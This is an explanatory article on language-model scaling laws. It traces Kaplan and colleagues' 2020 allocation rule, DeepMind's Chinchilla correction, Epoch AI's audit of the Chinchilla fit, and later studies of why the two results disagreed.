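# Kaplan's scaling laws, the Chinchilla correction and the attempts to reconcile them

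## The 2020 study: small training runs and the advice to build larger models

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers use them mainly to plan large training runs, which cost too much to repeat. They measure a trend on small models and extend it to the one large model they can afford.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They worked out how to divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text, and advised putting most of any increase into size. Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and its model Chinchilla outperformed a much larger one.

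### Terms and the central question

The models in both studies process text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and training adjusts a model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss, L, is the average error of those predictions, in nats per token. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the token that came next a probability of about 1 in 20. The loss cannot reach zero, since nobody can foresee every word a writer will choose. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a follow-up from the same OpenAI group, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) treat the part that cannot be removed, the irreducible loss E, as an estimate of the randomness in the data.

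N stands for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and D for the number of training tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes how the parameters should change, takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs.

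At a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles N must halve D. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and the two teams disagree about how it should change as budgets grow. Both describe the optimal model size with a power law, N ∝ C^a. Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that D then grows as C^(1−a). When compute increases a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5 gives a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text, while an exponent of 0.73 gives a model 29 times larger trained on only 3.5 times as much text.

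In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data and training time, loss falls with model size N as N^−0.076, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. A loss of 4.0 drops to 3.8 after one doubling and to 3.6 after two. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, which is easy to extend beyond the data.

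Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of B tokens, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. S steps therefore use D = B × S tokens. The learning rate sets the size of those changes. A typical learning-rate schedule raises it from near zero during a warmup period and later lowers it (decay).

### The training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the standard network design for language, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their dataset, WebText2, held about 23 billion tokens from 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and rated favourably. To measure the effect of scarce data, they also trained on samples as small as 22 million tokens. Most runs used the same batch size, 2^19 (about 0.5 million) tokens, and the same learning-rate schedule, with 3,000 steps of warmup and then a smooth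 decay to zero at step 250,000. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) converts the warmup to about 1.57 billion tokens and the whole schedule to about 131 billion, or nearly six passes through WebText2.

This gradual decay of the learning rate suits models that train until they stop improving. To estimate what a smaller budget could achieve, the team used the loss each model had reached partway through its long run instead of training separate, shorter runs. It then compared the model sizes at equal compute. Early in a run, the learning rate had barely begun to fall.

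The parameter counts leave out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn each vocabulary item and each position in the text into a vector. The team excluded them because models of different depths then fell on a single trend line. This omits nearly all of the parameters in the smallest models. By the paper's formulas, a one-layer network of width 8 has 768 non-embedding parameters and about 410,000 embedding parameters, whereas in the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model the embeddings make up about 5% of the total. Pearce and Song attribute much of the overestimate in the 2020 exponent to this choice and the small scale of the runs. Porian and colleagues also point to the long warmup and untuned training settings.

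Other design choices mattered less. At a fixed parameter count N, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent, so the team could describe a model by N alone.

### From learning curves to an allocation rule

The team fitted the training curves, from the end of warmup onward, with one formula:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would approach with unlimited training. The second is the penalty for stopping after S steps, where S is the number of steps needed with a very large batch. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first term is about 2.35, and the penalty is about 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. Training ten times longer therefore lowers the loss by about 0.25 nats, and further training could lower it by only about 0.05 more. Making the model ten times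 larger would lower the first term by 0.38.

Compute enters by substitution. Since C = 6NBS, the number of steps is S = C/(6NB), and the second term becomes (2,100 × 6NB / C)^0.76. At a fixed C, increasing N now has two effects: the first term shrinks because the model is larger, and the second grows because the budget covers fewer steps. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

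0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term)

so the penalty should equal about 10% of the first term. Kaplan and colleagues drew a practical instruction from this: stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Compared with training to within 2% of that level, they calculated, the efficient procedure reaches the same loss with 2.7 times more parameters, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

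The rule for how model size N grows with compute C follows from the fixed ratio between the terms. If the batch B stays constant, N^−0.077 must shrink in proportion to (N/C)^0.76. Rearranging gives N ∝ C^(0.76/0.837), or about C^0.91, so nearly all extra compute would go into size. The team measured a similar exponent, 0.88, directly from its fixed-batch runs.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also reports that loss falls as D^−0.095 when data is the only limit, faster than the N^−0.076 for size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict the advice to favour size. However, the data exponent describes a large model trained repeatedly on a small, fixed sample until its test loss stops improving. The allocation rule is based on the exponent of 0.76 for training steps on plentiful text, which means that the penalty for a short run shrinks quickly as steps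 are added.

### The batch-size adjustment

A constant batch is not the most economical choice, and the team corrected for it with an earlier theory. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, start from the fact that each step only estimates the best direction of change from a sample of the data. In a very small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch does almost as much good as taking two steps. In a very large batch the estimate is already accurate, and doubling it mostly wastes compute. The critical batch size marks the transition. To reach a given loss, the steps S and the examples E obey

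(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

where Smin and Emin are the smallest numbers that could suffice, and the critical batch size is Emin/Smin. Training at exactly that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples, and hence twice the minimum compute, Cmin.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depends on the loss and not directly on N. It is roughly 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, and it doubles with every 13% fall in loss. They then converted the compute of each run into the minimum that would have sufficed:

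Cmin = C / (1 + B/Bcrit)

The conversion lowers the exponent because it reduces small compute budgets much more than large ones. At a loss of 6, typical of a tiny model, the critical batch is about 40,000 tokens, so a batch of 0.5 million was far too large and Cmin is only about one-fourteenth of C. At a loss of 3, the critical batch is about 1.1 million tokens and Cmin is two-thirds of C. According to the paper's fits, going from the first loss to the second takes about a million times more Cmin but only some 110,000 times more C, while the optimal model grows about 25,000-fold. Spreading that growth over the wider range of compute gives an exponent of 0.73 instead of about 0.87, which reproduces almost all of the drop from the raw 0.88 to the adjusted 0.73.

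The learning-curve formula gives a similar exponent if the batch size can grow as the loss falls. That exponent is 1/(1 + 0.077/0.21 + 0.077/0.76), where 0.21 comes from the critical-batch law. The paper reports it as 0.71, although the rounded constants in its tables give about 0.68. The team counted the match with the directly measured 0.73 as confirmation, but this confirmation is limited because both figures rely on the same runs and the same batch correction.

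With N ∝ C^0.73, data grows as C^0.27. Almost all of that growth goes into larger batches (C^0.24), and the number of steps hardly changes (C^0.03). Kaplan and colleagues considered their results consistent with no growth in steps at all. They were "not especially confident" in the critical-batch law far outside the losses they had measured. The theory treats every small batch as equally efficient, but Porian and colleagues later found that batches below a certain optimum made results worse. Researchers still use the split between steps and batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a scaling law with separate terms for the two and recovers earlier findings about the critical batch size.

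### The rule at a large budget

The published rule is N = 1.3 × 10^9 × Cmin^0.73, where Cmin is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. An example budget is 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, close to what DeepMind later used to train Chinchilla.

Training at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum compute, so Cmin is half the budget, or 2.88 × 10^23 FLOPs (about 3,333 petaflop/s-days). The optimal model then has 1.3 billion × 3,333^0.73, or about 485 billion, parameters. With the full budget C, it would train on D = C/(6N), or about 200 billion tokens, which is less than half a token per parameter.

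| Actual compute (FLOPs) | Cmin (petaflop/s-days) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^20 | 1 | 1.3 billion | 22 billion | 17 |
| 1.7 × 10^22 | 100 | 37 billion | 77 billion | 2.0 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 3,333 | 485 billion | 200 billion | 0.4 |

In the first row, which is within the range of the team's own models, the rule gives 17 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 or so that people now associate with Chinchilla. The recommendation becomes extreme only when the rule is extrapolated. A full 250,000-step run of the largest model in the study would have used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, and the last row extends the trend to almost 500 times that compute. The batch adjustment makes a large difference at that scale. The raw law, which Porian and colleagues quote as 1.6 × 10^9 × C^0.88 with C in petaflop/s-days, would give 3.7 trillion parameters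 and only 26 billion tokens.

Loss also changes little near the optimal model size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. This leaves developers room for moderate mistakes, but it makes the exponent hard to measure. Near a loss of 3, by their compute law, 20% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats, while they estimate the variation between runs with different random seeds at about 0.02.

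The team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and this advice influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's next large model. Within the year, Henighan and colleagues seemed to support it, measuring exponents between 0.64 and 0.75 for images, video, paired text and images, and mathematics problems. They skipped the batch adjustment but again counted only non-embedding parameters, so any error from that count could have affected every domain.

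### A conflict between the laws, and other caveats

The 2020 paper also contains evidence against extending its own rule indefinitely. Compute-optimal loss falls as Cmin^−0.050. But under the rule, data grows only as about Cmin^0.26, so the data law (loss proportional to D^−0.095) allows loss to fall no faster than about Cmin^−0.03. The first curve is steeper, so at some point it must predict a lower loss than the available data permits. Data would also need to grow as Cmin^0.54 to keep overfitting under control, which is about twice the rule's exponent.

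Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossing near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, at a loss of about 1.7 nats. They warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Their simplest interpretation was that the laws fail at or before that point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text, which would make its loss a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues returned to the inconsistency later that year but did not resolve it.

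The crossing was several orders of magnitude beyond any run in the paper, but not far beyond the budgets to which developers soon applied the rule. The worked example uses 3,333 petaflop/s-days, a third of the estimated 10^4 for the crossing and well within the stated margin of error, so by the team's own estimate the laws might already have failed at that scale.

Kaplan and his colleagues had no theory for why the laws held, so they could not say in advance where the laws would stop holding. They also acknowledged that their fits were poor for the smallest datasets and that their compute estimate left out a cost that grows with the length of the text a model processes at once. They tried many learning-rate schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and judged the choice mostly irrelevant, provided that the summed learning rate was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final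 decay. They added that a short run might tolerate a higher learning rate than a run to convergence, but they had not tried higher rates for short runs. The allocation rule depends on comparing large models trained briefly with small models trained for longer, so a setting that hurts performance more at some run lengths than at others can shift the rule's exponent.

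## The 2022 study: larger training runs, a direct test and an audit of the fit

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind matched the learning-rate schedule to the planned length of each run. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in the analysis had more than 500 million parameters. The parameter counts include embeddings, and no run went through the data more than once.

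### Three estimates of the size exponent

One estimate uses the lowest points of the training curves. The team took models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with run lengths that spanned a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. A power law through these points gave a = 0.50. Every selected point fell in the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had almost finished decaying.

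Another estimate comes from fixed-compute curves, which the paper calls IsoFLOP profiles. For each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, the team trained models of many sizes, each on just enough tokens to use up the budget. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the loss forms a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the optimal size, and fitted a power law to the nine results, which gave a = 0.49. The same method, with four budgets each on C4, a collection of web text, and on code from GitHub, gave 0.50 and 0.53.

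For the last estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues pooled the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted one formula to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the second and third terms are the penalties for limited model size and limited training text. An optimizer searched for the five constants that best fit the observed losses, starting from each of 4,500 combinations of initial values. The measure of mismatch, the Huber loss, grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which limits the influence of outlier runs.

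As with the 2020 formula, the optimal split at a fixed budget is the point where the benefit of a slightly larger model and the cost of less training cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The size exponent is therefore a = β/(α+β), and the data exponent is α/(α+β). When α and β are equal, size and data both grow as the square root of compute. When β is larger than α, the data penalty shrinks faster as text is added, so less extra text is needed and more of the added compute goes into size. Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and reported a = 0.46.

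| Method | Exponent a | 80% interval | Optimal parameters at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest points of training curves | 0.50 | 0.488–0.502 | 67 billion |
| Fixed-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.462–0.534 | about 61 billion |
| Parametric fit | 0.46 | 0.454–0.455 | 40 billion |

All three exponents are far below the 0.73 of the 2020 study, and the team concluded that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. However, the parametric fit gives a noticeably smaller optimal model at large budgets than the other two methods do, and its interval is so narrow that it excludes the paper's own estimate of 0.46.

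### Two direct tests

Hoffmann and colleagues compared their rule with the earlier one at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. By their calculation, the 2020 rule gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, while the training-curve method gives 2.86 billion. They trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The budget allowed about 35 billion training tokens for the larger model and about 60 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

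This test compared one run of each model. A later refit of the parametric formula, described below, predicts a gap of only about 0.01 nats between them, which is less than the variation of about 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues had reported between random seeds.

The larger test used the same compute budget as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods placed the optimal model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

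Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 of the Pile test sets used in the comparison. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the text-prediction results because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla also takes less compute to run, since it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

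Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and amount of training data. Chinchilla was trained with AdamW, a newer version of Gopher's optimizer Adam, and with a higher-precision copy of the parameters. It also had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of training text. When the team tested the optimizer and precision changes on a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's setup clearly outperformed Gopher's. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from better training methods, but the team did not retrain Gopher with them to measure how much.

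The comparison is also a loose test of the exponent. Gopher did not represent the 2020 rule exactly, because it was smaller than the 485 billion parameters the rule gives for this budget. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. Because the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, the comparison shows that Gopher was too large for its budget, but not whether the best size was 40, 70 or 100 billion.

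The Chinchilla researchers also saw signs that a single power law was too simple. When they fitted the first, middle and last thirds of the lowest-loss points separately, the slopes differed, and the optimal model size grew more slowly at high compute. Projections from small models would then overestimate the best size for large ones, as Kaplan's may have done. The researchers left this curvature out of their own rule and warned that their projections might still be too high.

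### The audit of the parametric fit

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the parametric fit's low recommendation to this curvature. They reasoned that the Huber loss treated many low-compute runs as outliers, so the high-compute runs dominated the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues audited the fit for the research group Epoch AI and found a different cause, which they reported in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

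Unlike the other two methods, which describe only compute-optimal models, the formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data. Developers can use it, for example, to decide how much longer to train a small model that will be cheap to serve. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that had relied on the formula's published constants, including some of Epoch AI's own.

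DeepMind had not released the individual losses as a table, so the auditors recovered them from a figure that shows each run as a coloured dot. They converted the figure to a format that stores the coordinates of each dot, then read model size and compute from its position and loss from its colour. The colour scale limited the precision of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter. Fitting the same formula to the remaining 240 gave different constants:

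| | E | A | B | α | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.46 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 2,085 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.51 |

The published constants matched the recovered losses poorly, and the refit had a smaller error on 90% of the runs. Most of the gap came from rounding. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the auditors found the more precise 0.2849 in comments in its source files. For a run of 100 billion tokens, rounding β down raises the data penalty by about 13%, since (10^11)^0.0049 is about 1.13. Even with the precise constants, the original fit remained significantly worse than the refit.

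The confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random samples of the runs and measuring how much the results vary. Their 80% interval for a was 0.001 wide, while the auditors' own bootstrap gave a width of about 0.05, roughly 50 times larger. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval of 0.001 would require 2,500 times as many runs as the auditors used, or about 600,000, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

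One error in the optimization explains both the remaining misfit and the narrow intervals. The original code averaged the mismatch over all runs instead of summing it. Averaging does not change which constants are best, but it makes every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The optimizer stops when improvements become negligible, so it stopped too soon. In the bootstrap, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the repeated fits gave similar results and the intervals were narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues report that Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the 2022 paper, confirmed this explanation on Twitter after the first version of the audit appeared.

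### The two fits at Chinchilla's budget

At 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the correction raises the optimal model size, N = G(C/6)^a, by about 80%. C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the original constants, G = 1.30 and a = 0.4565, the optimal N is 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565, or about 40 billion parameters. With the refit constants, G = 0.120 and a = 0.5126, it is about 72 billion.

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
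|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as rounded in the paper | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 1.93 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 1.92 |
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 1.97 |

Under the original constants, the ratio of tokens to parameters rises slowly with the budget, and the auditors quote it as about 70. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, so the paper's own formula implied that its flagship model was too large. The refit removes this conflict, because its recommended size is almost exactly Chinchilla's. Its exponent of 0.51 is also close to the 0.50 and 0.49 from the other two methods, neither of which depended on the faulty optimization. The audit therefore corrected the formula and strengthened the case for growing size and data together. But it used DeepMind's own runs, so any flaw in how the team trained or measured its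 models would affect the refit too.

The test against Gopher could not have exposed the error, because both sets of constants predict that Chinchilla should have the lower loss, by about 0.05 nats with the original values and 0.03 with the refit. Following the wrong formula would also have had only a modest effect. By the refit, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on this budget would have a loss only 0.003 nats above the minimum, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute, compared with about half for Gopher's split.

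The uncertainty grows with extrapolation. At budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

### Checks on the recovered data

The audit depends on how accurately the auditors read data points from a figure, and Derek Jones questioned their reading in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 post on the blog Shape of Code. Jones extracted the points directly from the original PDF and found that the compute values agreed with the auditors' values but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The size axis has no tick marks, so the auditors had estimated its scale from the positions of the text labels, while Jones used a dashed line that passes through the 40-billion label. If that line marked exactly 40 billion, the distance from 10 to 100 billion on the logarithmic axis would be 2.51 times the distance from the line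 to 100 billion. In the auditors' coordinates it was 2.48 times. After corresponding with them, Jones worked out from a neighbouring plot that the line is at about 39.55 billion, which is enough to account for the 10% difference. That position also gives a ratio of 2.48, so the auditors' scale appears to have been right. Using the other scale makes little difference to the result. With it, Jones obtained α = 0.33 and β = 0.37, which implies an exponent a of about 0.53, within about one standard error of the audit's 0.51.

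Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, avoided the problem by decoding a different figure, where position shows both loss and size. From 115 runs, they obtained an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. Errors in reading the figure therefore cannot explain why the audit's interval was so much wider than DeepMind's.

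In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the parameter counts of all 50 models listed in the 2022 paper from their published dimensions. A standard formula gave results that differed from every reported count, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, matched the reported counts for 44 models. The researchers repeated the audit's fit with each version of the counts, and the optimal ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

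They then distorted the counts on purpose to see what would break the result:

- **Multiplying every count by the same factor** changed the optimal ratio but left it constant across budgets. The fit absorbed the factor into A and kept α almost unchanged.
- **Adding or subtracting a constant** tilted the trend, because a fixed amount matters much more to a small model than to a large one. Changes of up to 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48. With β near 0.37, that corresponds to a size exponent between about 0.65 and 0.43.
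- **Stretching or compressing the range of sizes** on a logarithmic scale also tilted the trend, since α changes in inverse proportion to the stretch. Jones's alternative scale is a mild case, lengthening each tenfold step by about 1%.
- **Adding random noise** mainly widened the intervals, although strong noise also raised the estimated ratio.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their evidence supports this for errors of the size they found in the Chinchilla paper. But shifting the parameter counts by a constant had a large effect, which is a warning for any study that leaves out embedding parameters, as the 2020 one did. Their tests changed only the parameter counts, so they do not address the curvature or the choice of formula.

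Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined the parabolas behind the fixed-compute estimate. The curve of loss against model size at a fixed compute budget is slightly lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true optimum even when the data contain no noise. For a surface like Chinchilla's, this shifts the estimated optimal size by at most a few percent and leaves the exponent unchanged. The exponent is biased if the tested sizes drift away from the optimum as budgets grow, and the team found signs of such drift in DeepMind's curves. In their simulations, the combined errors in the projected token count reached about 35%, far too little to turn an exponent of 0.5 into 0.73.

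They also fitted the full formula to 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs, and obtained exponents of 0.56 to 0.57. One would expect a higher exponent at low compute, given the curvature in the 2022 paper. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a different formula to 235 of the recovered runs and finds an optimum of about 36 tokens per parameter, almost twice the usual figure.

The same formula, fitted to the same data, can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative constants that match the observed losses at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. They used four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and extrapolated each fit to 300 times the largest compute in the set. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a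 factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

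## Why the two studies disagreed: algebra and repeated experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used losses from partway through a 131-billion-token schedule as the losses of shorter runs. Lowering the learning rate late in a run reduces the loss, because smaller updates let the parameters settle. A model 5 billion tokens into that schedule has had almost none of this benefit, so its loss is higher than it would be under a schedule planned for 5 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look less effective than they could be and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

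The explanation was plausible because DeepMind had shown by experiment that a run ends with a higher loss if its schedule is much too long. But the team had not shown that the mismatch changes the allocation rule, as Porian and colleagues point out. An error that raises the loss of every model equally at a given budget does not change the best size. It changes the exponent only if it raises the loss more for some sizes than for others, and if that difference varies with the budget. In June 2024, two independent teams published tests of the hypothesis, and both found that other causes mattered more.

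### The effect of leaving out embeddings

Pearce and Song worked mostly with algebra. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan's team would have measured by counting only non-embedding parameters in small models. If M is the non-embedding count and N the total, their relation between the two is

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

The second term is the size of the embedding table, which grows as the cube root of the non-embedding parameters if depth grows in proportion to width. In that case, the non-embedding parameters grow as the cube of the width, while the table, with one vector per vocabulary item, grows only in proportion to the width. When Pearce and Song fitted the relation to the dimensions of DeepMind's models without fixing the exponent, they got 0.34, close to one third.

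They then substituted this expression for N in the loss formula:

L = E + A/(M + 47,491 × M^(1/3))^α + B/(C′/6M)^β

Here C′ = 6MD is the compute excluding embeddings. On logarithmic axes, the best M for each C′ follows a curve rather than the straight line of a power law. The table gives the curve's slope, called the local size exponent, calculated from their formula with Epoch AI's refit constants.

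| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Local size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% | 0.54 |

The curve bends because, in this accounting, small models gain little from added size. Doubling M always halves the number of tokens that a fixed C′ allows, but at 1 million non-embedding parameters it makes the whole model only 39% larger, because the embedding table grows slowly. At 1 billion, it makes the model 97% larger. The best choice at a small budget is therefore a small M with plenty of data. As budgets grow, this disadvantage shrinks, so the optimal M rises faster than it does at large scale.

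To imitate the 2020 study, Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law to the lowest points. The exponent was 0.78 with the refit constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones. The corresponding exponents for total parameters were 0.51 and 0.46.

This simulation applies the formula to models much smaller than those it was fitted to. DeepMind's smallest models had tens of millions of total parameters, while the smallest simulated model has about 440,000. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on a collection of books. The exponent was 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 with non-embedding parameters. Both exponents come from the same runs, so only the way parameters were counted can explain the difference. But most of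 the parameters in such small models are embeddings, so leaving them out probably changes the exponent more here than it would in larger models.

They also used models of this size to test the learning-rate schedule, counting total parameters throughout. Without decay, the exponent was 0.58 when all models shared one learning rate and 0.49 when each model had its best rate. With decay, it was 0.46 for a single run per model, as in the 2020 study, and 0.49 for six run lengths per model with the decay matched to each, as in the Chinchilla study. Matching the decay to the run length therefore raised the exponent slightly, whereas it should have lowered it if Hoffmann and colleagues' hypothesis were correct.

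The two original studies also disagreed about how fast the loss itself falls with compute. Before the batch adjustment, Kaplan and colleagues found that the lowest achievable loss falls as C^−0.057. The Chinchilla formula implies that the loss above E falls much faster, as C^−0.178 with the refit constants. Part of the difference arises because the 2020 formula left out E. If the loss is 3.6 nats, of which 1.8 are irreducible, ten times more compute cuts the other 1.8 by a third but the total by only 17%, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.08 in a formula without E. When Pearce and Song also switched to non-embedding compute and Kaplan's model sizes, their simulated curves gave an exponent of −0.069 (−0.066 with the original constants), which is much closer to −0.057 but still steeper. They advised later researchers to count total parameters and to include E.

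### Repeating the 2020 study

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by experiment and then removed the suspected errors one at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's dataset, and RefinedWeb, which resembles a large part of DeepMind's. The models had a more modern design than Kaplan's 2020 models, but the batch size, warmup and decay, measured in tokens, were the same.

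| Setup (each row keeps the earlier corrections, except as noted) | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan et al. | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to run length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
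| Batch size, learning rate and β2 tuned; no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

The first row is close to Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88.

The output layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every vocabulary item. Looking up an input embedding takes almost no compute, but the output layer multiplies by a full table at every token. Kaplan's models used the same table for both, which may be why the team left out the output layer's compute. This omits 94% of the compute for the smallest model in the new experiments and 8% for the largest, so it understates small compute budgets far more than large ones and changes the slope of the trend.

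Kaplan's warmup of 1.57 billion tokens was too long for small models. At the smallest budget in the new experiments, 1.25 × 10^16 FLOPs, even the smallest model can train on only about 400 million tokens, so it stops a quarter of the way through the warmup, with its learning rate still far too low. At such budgets, a smaller model trained on more tokens does better because it gets further through the warmup. This inflates the optimal amount of data at small budgets. At higher budgets, the models finish the warmup, so the optimal amount of data grows slowly and most of the extra compute goes into larger models. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one whose length in tokens equals the number of parameters.

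They then tested the DeepMind hypothesis by training a separate run, with its own full learning-rate decay, for each combination of model size and budget. This lowered the exponent by only 0.03 and roughly doubled the computation required. At the budgets they studied, the best run never exceeded 10 billion tokens, over which Kaplan's schedule lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues were right that the 2020 models were trained with practically no decay. Decay also lowered the loss substantially, more so at larger budgets, but hardly changed which model size was best.

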